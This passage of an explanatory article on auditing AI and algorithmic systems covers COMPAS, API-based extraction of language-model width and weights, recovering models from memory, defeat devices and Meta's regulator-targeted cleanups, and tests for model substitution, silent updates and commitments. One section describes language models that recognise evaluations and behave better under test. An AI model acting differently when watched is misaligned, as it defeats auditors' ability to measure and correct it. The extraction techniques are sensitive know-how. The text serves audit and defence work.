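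Rudin and colleagues tried to isolate age instead. According to the developer's documentation, the score is a weighted sum of the defendant's age, the age at first arrest and several subscales, and only the two ages can lower it. A person with no criminal history and the lowest value on every subscale should therefore have the lowest possible score for someone of that age. If the documentation is right, a plot of everyone's scores against their ages should have a straight lower edge.

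The edge was curved, and for the general score it fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. The researchers fitted this curve to 100 people with no known criminal history whose age at first arrest was their current age. When they subtracted the curve from the scores, they found that the remainder did not necessarily depend on race.

They also argued that ProPublica's adjustment was invalid because it assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published code put defendants into three age bands instead, but the objection still has some merit because Rudin and colleagues' curve falls by about 0.8 between ages 25 and 45, which the code treated as one band. If Black defendants in that band were younger on average, part of the effect of age would have looked like an effect of race.

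The reconstruction of COMPAS works only if, at most ages, the data include somebody with the lowest value on every subscale. The researchers had all four inputs to the criminal involvement subscale, but none of the 22 inputs to the subscales for substance abuse and for work and education. They acknowledged that only the developer could verify their hypotheses. Their result is good evidence that the documentation was misleading and weaker evidence about race. It doesn't change the false positive rates ProPublica found, 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, though the researchers showed that a model using only age would be equally unfair by ProPublica's definition. An auditor who could submit invented questionnaires to COMPAS would settle the question about age with a few dozen queries.

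### What output scores reveal about a language model

Equation-solving was later used on language models, where it exposed part of the architecture. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token that could come next. It computes these scores by multiplying a list of h internal numbers by a large matrix, the final layer. The number h, called the model's width, is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens.

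This difference in size reveals the width. Suppose h is 2 and there are five tokens. Every list of five scores is then a mixture of the same two lists, so once the auditor has two independent lists, any further list will be a combination of them. To estimate h, the auditor collects lists from more than h prompts and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors make the count inexact, so the auditor looks for the point at which additional lists suddenly contribute almost nothing. On an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues measured 2,047.

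Commercial services didn't return complete lists of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for only the five most likely tokens. But it also let users add a bias to chosen tokens, which was meant for steering the output. Adding a large bias B to an unlikely token i pushed it into the top five, next to the token R that was already the most likely. The difference between their logits was then

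zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B,

where the y's are the reported log-probabilities. Repeating this with four tokens at a time produced the whole list.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the widths of five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five measurements were exactly right. The researchers published widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, but withheld the widths of two GPT-3.5 versions at OpenAI's request. Measuring a width cost between $1 and $800. For ada and babbage, they also recovered the final layer for less than $20, except for an unknown transformation that mixes its columns.

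Working separately, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650 from nearly 6,000 outputs. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only make a model look wider. They considered the leak a benefit to the public, since it also lets customers detect unannounced changes to a model.

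OpenAI and Google changed their services in response to Carlini and colleagues' work. By October 2025, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. More services offer them on OpenRouter, a marketplace that also carries many open models. When Timothée Chauvin and colleagues tested services there for *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), 164 of the 710 they could reach returned log-probabilities. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports, in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, that requesting log-probabilities from the newer GPT-5 series produces an error saying reasoning models don't support them.

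Researchers have since found ways around some of these restrictions. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) need only the log-probability of the one token that the model produces. They send prompts, such as mixtures of emoji and Braille, that make the next token very unpredictable. They sample each prompt up to a million times, so that many tokens appear under most of the prompts, and then compare the log-probabilities of those shared tokens across prompts.

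They also time the model's response to long prompts. The time grows roughly with

number of layers × width × (prompt length)²,

so once they have calibrated the formula on open models and estimated the width, they can solve for the number of layers. From the two they estimate the total number of weights.

On 32 open models that the researchers ran themselves, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the estimates of the number of layers and the total number of weights were off by about half. The method typically used 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. It doesn't work on a service that withholds all log-probabilities.

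A model's text answers alone allow a cruder estimate of its size. Obscure facts can't be worked out by reasoning, so a model has to store them, and a larger model can store more. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions on facts of increasing obscurity and used 93 open models to relate the share of correct answers to size. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in either direction, so for an estimate of 300 billion weights it runs from about 100 to 900 billion. For models trained to refuse many questions, the result is only a lower limit, because they may have stored answers that they don't give.

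Hiding the scores is also not enough if users can still add a bias to them. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) exploit the way computers round numbers. The gaps between the numbers a computer can store widen at each power of two, so a bias that pushes a score past a power of two changes how the computer rounds it, and this can change which token wins. From the winning tokens alone, the researchers can recover a pair of scores exactly in at most 52 queries if they know the number format and the range of the scores. In a separate experiment, also using only tokens, they extracted the whole final layer of a small model, up to a transformation. A provider can block the rounding leak by subtracting the largest score from all the others before adding the bias.

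An auditor could use these methods to test a provider's claim about the size of its model, but they reveal almost nothing about how the model treats people. Carlini and colleagues' attack recovers only the last of the model's many layers, and they saw no obvious way to extend it to the next.

### Models in apps, devices and memory

An auditor who has the software can look for the model directly. Many phone apps contain a complete model so that they can work offline, and the auditor can unpack the app and search for files in known model formats. Zhichuang Sun and colleagues did this with about 47,000 Android apps in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021). Of the apps that contained machine learning, 41% did not protect their models. The researchers could also extract models from 66% of the apps that did protect them, by running the apps and capturing the models once they were decrypted.

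Extracting a model from firmware, the software built into a device, usually takes more work because the manufacturer may have compiled the model into machine code, leaving no separate file to find. Researchers have built decompilers that recognise the loops a processor runs for each type of layer and use those loops to recover the weights. These tools read the program without running it, so they fail if the manufacturer has encrypted it.

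Encryption doesn't protect a model while it runs, because most processors can compute only with decrypted numbers. In memory forensics, an investigator copies a running machine's memory and searches the copy. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a tool for this called AI Psychiatry. They tested it on 30 models, including 24 they had given backdoors. Georgia Tech reports that they could recover all 30 and run them elsewhere.

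Weights alone are often not enough to run a model, because many developers write their own types of layer. The same group's newer system, ZEN, therefore also recovers the code. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a drone whose maker has encrypted its vision model. ZEN found 59,054 functions in the drone's memory and narrowed them to the 342 that belonged to the model. It compared these functions and the model's structure with a library of known open models, and the best match was YOLOv5, a popular program for detecting objects in images. The drone's version had eight new functions and three altered ones. ZEN applied these changes to an ordinary copy of YOLOv5 and loaded the drone's 9.3 million weights.

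The rebuilt model was as accurate as the original, and the researchers could examine its internals. They used its gradients to calculate small changes to images meant to cause errors in its output, and 82.3% of these attacks succeeded.

In the full test, ZEN received memory images from 21 systems: seven open models and two customised versions of each. It matched all 21 to the correct open model and produced working copies, even of a version in which 15 of the 18 functions were new or altered. The copies performed the same or nearly the same as the originals, although the researchers judged this for the Llama language models by reading 100 samples of text. When they tried to export the 14 customised models to a standard format without the recovered code, 13 would not run.

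The right original was always one of the seven in the library, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The test doesn't show what ZEN would do with a model built from scratch. ZEN also works only on systems written in Python with common machine-learning software, and it needs a complete copy of the system's memory. It would fail on chips that keep memory encrypted while a program runs. The prototype doesn't cover simple statistical models such as the lender's formula, and the regulator can't copy the memory of the lender's server without the lender's help.

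### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how tests and software analysis can support each other, although it involved no machine learning. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on roads in California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the official test on rollers in a laboratory.

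The engineers published these results in May 2014, but they could not tell from exhaust gas why the cars behaved differently on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for an update that did little. In September 2015, under pressure from regulators, it admitted that its software detected emissions tests.

Moritz Contag and colleagues described the mechanism in *How They Did It* (2017), after analysing the firmware of the engine controllers. The software stored curves of the distance a car covers over time in official tests. It ran the emission controls properly while the car stayed close to one of these curves, and switched to a mode that polluted more when the car departed from all of them. The researchers then wrote a program to search for this kind of code and ran it on about 900 firmware versions from an eight-year period. The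 program found a potential defeat device in more than 400.

The official test had failed because it was predictable, and the road test worked because the software didn't recognise it. The lender's regulator could make the same comparison by submitting copies of real applications that the lender has already decided to the test environment and checking whether the decisions match the original ones. If they didn't, finding out why would be harder than it was with Volkswagen, because Contag and colleagues could study software installed in millions of cars, while the lender's program stays on its own server.

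## Checking that the answers are honest and the model is the deployed one

A company that knows about an audit can treat the auditor's queries differently from everyone else's, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests. The lender could do this by adding one rule to its test environment. The auditor would then measure the gap between the groups precisely, but from false answers. Even honest answers may come from a different model than the one that decides real applications, or from a version that the lender replaces a month later.

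### The searches Meta learned to expect

Meta's public Ad Library lets anyone search Facebook and Instagram ads by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to see how many scam ads Meta let through. Meta's staff realised that the regulators were treating these searches as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters reported this on 31 December 2025, based on internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the story.

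Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted any ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, a memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then used the method in other countries, with lists of keywords "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

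Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said there was nothing misleading about this, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions protected some users, but they also made the regulators' searches useless for measuring how many scam ads remained. If the regulators' keywords match 100 of 1,000 scam ads, deleting those 100 reduces the total by only 10% but brings the regulators' count to zero.

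A company can also distort a study without trying to. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

### How few answers have to change

Suppose the lender's auditor submits 4,650 applications from each group, and the lender wants the gap to look like 5 points instead of 8. Each refusal in group B that it turns into an approval raises B's approval rate by 1/4,650. To hide 3 points, it needs to change

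(0.08 − 0.05) × 4,650 = 139.5, so 140 answers.

That is 1.5% of the 9,300 answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that, in general, the provider must change at least (true gap − tolerance) × (size of the smaller group in the audit set) answers. The smaller group sets the minimum because each changed answer moves its rate the most. With 400 applications split equally, two changed answers are enough to reduce the measured gap by one percentage point.

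The auditor can catch such changes with verification queries, which are audit inputs whose true deployed answers the auditor already knows from another route. For example, a rejected applicant may have shown the auditor her application and the refusal letter. If the lender's test environment approves the same application, the auditor has found a discrepancy. According to Godinot and colleagues, the chance of catching at least one changed answer is

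1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ,

where the provider has changed m of n answers, k is the number of verification queries, and q is the chance that the provider doesn't recognise one and leave its answer alone. With 50 verification queries and q = 0.8, the auditor catches the lender's 140 changes with probability

1 − (1 − 0.8 × 140 / 9,300)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.45.

The lender would therefore escape detection more than half the time. The auditor would need about 250 verification queries to catch the lender 95% of the time.

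With this sample, the auditor reports a breach only if the measured gap exceeds about 6.7 points, so the lender could aim for that figure instead of 5 and make even fewer changes. It would also need fewer changes if group B made up only a tenth of the audit set.

| What the lender does | Answers changed, of 9,300 | Chance that 50 verification queries catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces the gap to 5 points, equal groups | 140 | 45% |
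| Reduces the gap to 6.7 points, equal groups | 62 | 23% |
| Reduces the gap to 5 points, B is a tenth of the set | 28 | 11% |

The formula treats every answer as equally likely to be false, but a lender that wants to narrow the gap will approve people from B whom it would normally refuse, or refuse people from A whom it would normally approve. The auditor can therefore use 25 refused applicants from B and 25 approved ones from A as verification queries. This raises the chance of catching the 140 changes from 45% to between 63% and 74%, depending on which group's answers the lender changes.

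### Getting answers the provider doesn't know about

The auditor can get true answers most directly by sending queries through ordinary accounts, so that the provider takes them for normal use. This is easy with a public chatbot. Submitting invented applications to the lender could break the law, so the auditor would do better to ask real applicants for copies of their applications and decisions. Some applicants can obtain these through their data-protection rights, as the Uber drivers did.

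The provider may still recognise the queries, because a new account that sends hundreds of similar requests in an hour doesn't look like a customer. The lender also has records of everyone who has applied, so if the audit set consisted of 50 past applicants and 9,250 invented ones, the lender could easily guess which answers to leave unaltered. The auditor should draw the whole set from past applications, so that the lender can't tell which applicants have shown their letters to the auditor.

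Covert queries are more useful for checking individual answers than for measuring the gap again. With 520 applications per group, the auditor's estimate of the gap has a margin of error of 6 points, so it would not reliably reveal that the lender had hidden 3 points. But if the auditor submits the same application both openly and covertly, even one mismatch between the answers needs an explanation.

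A mismatch may have an innocent explanation. The lender may have updated its model since the original decision, the credit bureau may have new information, or an employee may have overruled the system. If honest mismatches occur in 1% of cases, 50 verification queries will produce at least one about 39% of the time. The auditor should ask the lender to explain each mismatch and check whether the decisions all changed in the same direction. Repeated approvals in the audit for applicants from B who were originally refused, with no changes in the other direction, would be much stronger evidence than a few scattered differences.

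Experiments by Goyal and colleagues showed that an auditor who can inspect a model's hidden layers can sometimes detect substituted answers. Someone who receives only approvals and refusals can't do this.

### Using knowledge of the right answers

Even without answers from the deployed model, the auditor may know what a good model's answers should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has privately collected a set of cases with correct labels. A provider that changes answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes on those cases, so the auditor suspects manipulation if there are more mistakes than a competent model should make.

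The auditor has to keep the labels secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, if such answers exist. Public datasets are therefore a poor choice for this check.

Secrecy doesn't help if the correct labels are perfectly fair, because the altered answers can then move closer to what the auditor expects. Let δ be the distance from the auditor's labels to the nearest set of answers with no gap, and τ the largest distance the auditor accepts from an honest model. If every model within τ of the labels is equally likely, the probability of detection rises from zero when δ is zero to one when δ equals τ. The auditor wants a small τ, but it can't be smaller than the error rate of honest models.

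The researchers tested this on census data, predicting whether a person had a job, and on celebrity photographs. To simulate a dishonest provider, they applied standard methods for making models fairer only to the answers in the audit. The provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, which was often the whole gap. They then increased the audit set from 100 cases to 5,000. For one task, deciding whether a person in a photograph was smiling, the gap the provider could hide shrank to zero. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models agree with the labels and false answers stand out. In the other three settings they plotted, the provider could still hide some of the gap however many cases the auditor had.

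Lending is a harder task because the lender's 140 changes would add at most 1.5 percentage points to its error rate, while the honest models in these experiments had error rates from about 10% to 20%. The auditor also can't know whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and the lender is most likely to change its answers for refused applicants from B.

### Hiding the audit set in a larger one

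A lender that doesn't know which answers count can't change just enough of them. Godinot and colleagues' protocol, R²esPIR, hides the audit set from the provider inside a larger set. For the lender it would work as follows:

1. The auditor and the lender agree on a large candidate set, say 46,500 applications from each group.
2. The lender runs its model on all 93,000 and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a digest, which is a commitment to those answers.
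3. The auditor picks about 4,650 applications from each group at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares it with the tolerance.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a method for reading one entry of a database without the owner learning which one. Suppose the stored answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, with a 1 in the wanted position, and encrypts it. The encryption lets the lender calculate with the numbers without reading them. The lender multiplies each stored answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds the results:

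1×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 1.

The result is also encrypted, and only the auditor can decrypt it. The lender did the same work for every position, so it can't tell which answer the auditor read. The auditor learns no more than in an ordinary audit of the same size, which protects the lender's secrets. The calculation is fast because it uses only the stored answers and doesn't run the model. Godinot and colleagues measured about a millisecond for one retrieval from a 128-kilobyte database. Storing 93,000 yes-or-no answers takes only about 12 kilobytes.

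The lender now has to reduce the gap across the whole candidate set. It also needs some margin, because the auditor's random sample may show a larger gap than the full set. Godinot and colleagues calculate that a provider can pass with probability 1 − δ if it changes

(true gap − tolerance + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

answers, where δ is now the accepted chance of failing, and n and N are the sizes of the smaller group in the audit set and the candidate set. For a 95% chance of passing, the lender's margin is 4.3 points, so it would change

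(0.03 + 0.0434) × 46,500 ≈ 3,410 answers,

or 3.7% of the total. Fifty verification queries would catch this about 77% of the time, compared with 45% in the ordinary audit.

However, the number of changes given by the theorem is enough to pass but is not the minimum, because its margin comes from a conservative, Hoeffding-type inequality. By the normal approximation, a margin of 1.6 points is sufficient. The lender would then change about 2,140 answers, or 2.3%, and the verification queries would detect the changes about 60% of the time. If the lender accepted an even chance of failing, it could change 1.5% of the answers, the same share as in the ordinary audit. With the larger set, the lender must change more answers, but the chance of detection depends on the share it changes.

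Godinot and colleagues' experiments have a similar weakness. They used data on credit-card defaults, COMPAS scores and hate speech, and assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap. For race in the COMPAS data, the provider changed 39 answers in the ordinary audit and 156 under R²esPIR, and the chance that 50 verification queries would catch the manipulation rose from 68% to 90%. The chance rose from 20% to 36% for gender in the credit-card data, and from 1.5% to 2.8% for language in the hate-speech data, where the smallest group made up only 8% of the cases.

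The paper's figures imply that in all seven settings the margin was larger than the tolerance, so no number of changes could satisfy the formula. The researchers then counted the changes needed to remove the whole gap. Removing all of it instead of half doubles the share of answers a provider changes, which accounts for most of the improvement. A provider willing to take more risk could have changed fewer answers.

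R²esPIR also can't show that the answers came from the deployed model. The digest stops the lender from changing answers after storing them, but the lender could have used a fairer model, kept for audits, to produce all 93,000. If the two models disagreed on 5% of applications, 50 verification queries would still expose the switch about 87% of the time. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can manipulate the whole candidate set, and suggest that it could instead run its model on encrypted queries. That would remove the need for a shared set, but it takes far more computation.

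### Which model is answering

Researchers have studied substitution mostly in language models, because many companies sell access to the same model and a cheaper model can produce similar text. If the weights are public, the auditor can run the claimed model independently and compare its answers with the service's. The answers vary at random, so the auditor has to compare two collections of text instead of looking for exact matches.

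Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed an early test of this kind. It counts the positions at which two texts have the same character. If both collections come from the same model, texts from different collections should match about as often as texts from the same one. Suppose the claimed model writes CAT and CAR, and the service writes DOG and DOT. Each pair matches in two positions. Across the collections, only CAT and DOT match at all, in one position, so the average over the four combinations is 0.25. The test statistic is

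2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5,

and for identical models it would be zero on average. To see whether chance could explain the result, the auditor can shuffle the texts between the collections many times and recalculate.

With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Quantisation replaces a model's fractional numbers with integers of limited size to save memory, and a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test was much less likely to detect that a service had stored the numbers at half the usual precision. It almost always detected a switch to a different model, but the rate fell to about 75% for similar models, such as two versions of Llama.

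The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than $1. A failure means the text differed from what the published weights produce, which could also result from undisclosed settings. Together AI's services passed every test, and the researchers disclose that one of them, Percy Liang, co-founded that company.

Small changes remained hard to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from the service among answers that the auditor generates with the claimed model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. This test did better than two others in most settings where any of them worked, but none of the three reliably detected 8-bit quantised versions of Gemma and Mistral. Scores on standard exams are also a weak check. *Are You Getting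 What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a quantised model may score almost as well as the original, and that a provider can substitute another model for only some requests.

Honest services also differ from one another. They choose their own settings for randomness, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own instructions, often without saying so. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to allow for this. For each answer, they calculate how surprising the words are to the claimed model:

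z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / typical variation.

A word's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model assigns to that word. The test first adjusts the assumed temperature until the z-scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which removes most of the effect of unusual settings. It then counts the answers with z-scores above 3 and compares that count with the counts the claimed model produces under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

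They tried it on 26 services that they classified as honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. To measure detection, they simulated services that used another model for 10% of requests. The table shows how often the method detected the substitution from 200 requests when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substituted model | Short answers | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|
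| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| The same previous version, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the number of requests raised the outside provider's figures to 62% and 93%, but the last figure stayed at zero. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the two older tests for the same range of honest settings, both failed to detect the previous version at all. Their own test wrongly flagged one service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, although the service had openly documented that it adds its own instructions. Services using 4-bit numbers mostly passed when the answers were short. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees, but the auditor needs the claimed model's weights.

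Nobody outside the developer can run a closed model, so the reference answers have to come from the official service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 resellers in the code of 187 research papers. They audited 24 model offerings from three of these resellers, partly with fingerprinting, which involves sending specially designed questions and matching the answers to a library of known models. Eleven failed this check. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

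Zhang and colleagues caution that a drop in accuracy shows that a service doesn't reproduce the official one, but the cause could be a technical fault. They treat a fingerprint that matches another model as better evidence of substitution, though still not proof, and it doesn't show what the seller intended.

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can run stronger checks. Tests like the two older ones compare only the overall distribution of answers, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. A language model picks its words with random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. An auditor who knows the seed can rerun the claimed model with it and compare the answers word by word. A cryptographic proof of inference would go further by tying each answer to a model the provider has committed to, without revealing the weights.

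The lender's auditor has neither a copy of the model nor a public service to compare it with, so they have to rely on past decisions again. If the model in the test environment repeats 300 randomly chosen past decisions without a mismatch, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of disagreement, provided the lender hasn't recognised the cases.

### Silent updates

An audit describes the model on the day of the test. Providers update models for reasons such as safety and cost, and sometimes change them by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

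The auditor can detect a change by repeating the same queries at intervals. Repeating a full audit every day would be expensive, so Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which a small change to the model would have a large effect. At temperature zero, a language model picks the most likely next token. On a few prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and rounding and other small variations in the computation determine which one the model picks. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model always picks the same token.

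To find such prompts, they send many short inputs three times each and keep those that produce different answers. Later they send five of them three times each. If a tie is even, an unchanged model will give the same token three times in a row on a quarter of the prompts. It will do so on all five only about once in 1,000 checks:

(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024.

In tests on nine open models, the method separated changed models from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best previous black-box method reached 0.61 at a similar price. When the change was further training on a single example, the new method's AUROC was still 0.87.

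They then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. For one, the provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. The causes of the other changes are less certain. The method works only on services with border inputs, which the researchers found on 78% of the 131 services they later searched. It also can't show whether a change matters, since a new graphics chip could break a tie as easily as a new model could.

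The lender's auditor can use the same idea. The auditor finds applications just above and just below the approval threshold by repeatedly halving the range of incomes, as described earlier, and resubmits them every month. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.61 would leave most decisions the same but reverse those for applicants who had scored 0.605. If several decisions change, the auditor repeats the full measurement. The lender should not learn which applications are used for this check, or it could keep answering them with the old model.

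### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test, so even an honest provider's answers may mislead. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have reported statements in models' written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial or is probably an evaluation. Models also usually recognised the undisguised hiring test described earlier as a test. The lender's simple formula can't detect a test, although the software around it could.

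Recognition makes a measured failure rate hard to interpret. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 4% of ordinary conversations but in only 1% of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the auditor's conversations, the auditor will measure

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.2%,

little more than half the true rate. More conversations of the same kind would make this figure more precise without bringing it closer to 4%.

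The auditor can't tell from the model's remarks how much recognising a test changes its behaviour. A model may mention a test and behave as it would have anyway, or recognise one without mentioning it. The auditor can learn more by running the same scenario in several versions, some with obvious signs of a test and some based on real conversations, and comparing the model's behaviour. If it behaves worse in the realistic versions, the results from the obvious tests are probably too favourable.

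Covert accounts hide the auditor from the provider, but if they send the same artificial prompts as the declared audit, the model may detect the test in both cases. The two sets of answers would then match, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that they represent ordinary use. To avoid this, the auditor of a language model should take verification queries from conversations that users have agreed to share.

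## How a zero-knowledge proof about a model works

A cooperative lender can settle two of these questions without revealing the model's weights: whether its answers are honest and whether they come from the deployed model. It commits to the model and then proves, for example, that the model's approval gap on the audit set is within the tolerance.

### Kroll's sealed decision rule

In a February 2015 talk, Joshua Kroll, then a doctoral student at Princeton, described a tax authority that uses a secret rule to decide whom to audit. Taxpayers fear that the rule is biased or the software faulty, but publishing the rule would help tax evaders. Kroll's scheme would let each taxpayer check that the authority had fixed its rule in advance and that the rule, applied to their own data, gave the announced result. If the authority later showed its rule to a court, taxpayers could also check that it was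 the rule used on them.

Kroll set out the approach in his dissertation that year. Kroll and colleagues later explained it with separate commitments to the rule, a person's data and the decision. The authority publishes all three and proves in zero knowledge that the rule produces the decision when applied to the data. It uses the same commitment to the rule for everyone, so people can compare the commitments they received and see that the same rule was applied to all of them.

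Kroll and colleagues applied the idea to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards up to 50,000 visas a year. Programming errors had led the State Department to announce wrong results for the 2012 lottery. Reading the code would not let anyone check a draw, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and would pick different winners each time it ran. They proposed that the department commit to the program and the applications, derive all the random numbers from one starting value that the department could not control, and prove that the announced results followed from these inputs. The applicants' identities would stay secret. But they noted that proving the department hasn't added invented applicants is harder.

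This kind of proof shows that everyone faced the same rule, but the rule may still be bad. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggested also proving facts about the rule itself, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes similar tools for governments that grant access to encrypted data under secret rules. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) write in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that earlier research on auditing with zero-knowledge proofs did not extend to deep neural networks. Auditing these networks required better ways to turn their arithmetic into something a verifier can check with little computation.

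### Committing to the weights

The simplest commitment uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string that changes unpredictably if anything in the file changes:

commitment = Hash(weights, random number).

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines two properties that a commitment needs in a model audit. A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about its contents, and binding if nobody can feasibly find different contents that match it.

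The random number keeps the committed value hidden. Suppose the lender committed only to its approval threshold, one of the 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00, without the random number. The auditor could hash all 101 values and see which one matched. Adding a long secret random number to the hash would leave the auditor with far too many combinations to try.

Kroll and colleagues point out that a commitment alone doesn't stop the lender from publishing a meaningless string. The auditor would discover this only when the lender failed to open the commitment. A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem because the lender can't produce one without knowing contents that fit the commitment.

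### Rewriting the model as integer equations

Next, the lender has to express the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime p, a step called arithmetisation. Modulo p, only the remainder after division by p counts. With p = 101, 277 becomes 75 because 277 = 2 × 101 + 75. Every number therefore stays below p, and because p is prime, the verifier can divide by anything except zero. The examples below use 101, while *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving the output of language models, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion.

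The lender therefore has to quantise the weights by multiplying each one by a scale factor and rounding the result to an integer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves statements about such an integer copy because encoding ordinary floating-point arithmetic as equations would take much more work. In *Certified but Private* (2026), the weights in a layer typically share one scale factor.

Rounding can change decisions. Suppose the lender's formula for the log-odds is 0.54x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, and it approves anyone whose log-odds are at least 0.405, which corresponds to a score of 0.60. An applicant with x₁ = 2.7 and x₂ = 0 has log-odds of 0.458 and gets the loan. With a scale factor of 10, the weight 0.54 becomes 5, which stands for 0.5, and the applicant's log-odds fall to 0.35, below the threshold. A scale factor of 100 would preserve the decision, but larger factors mean larger numbers and slower proofs.

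The proof is about the integer model, so the lender has to use that model for real decisions too. Its outputs can differ from those of the usual version. Solberg's integer version of the large language model Qwen2.5-32B predicts the same most likely next token as the usual version at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text.

Division needs special treatment. Modulo 101, 17 divided by 5 is 64, because 5 × 64 = 320 leaves a remainder of 17. The model needs the ordinary answer, 3.4, rounded to 3. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues express the claim that a/c rounds to b as

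2a + c = 2c × b + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c.

For 17/5, the left side is 39, and b = 3 gives 39 = 10 × 3 + 9. If the lender claimed 4, r would have to be −1, which is outside the permitted range.

The numbers must also stay small enough not to wrap around the prime. If the prime is 101, 0 to 50 can stand for themselves and 51 to 100 for −50 to −1. A true total of 60 would count as −41, and a strong applicant would look like a very weak one. A dishonest provider could use this overflow to prove a false decision, so Solberg sets bounds that keep both sides of every equation below the prime.

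### Checking a matrix product at random

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each entry of the product comes from a row of the first matrix and a column of the second. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

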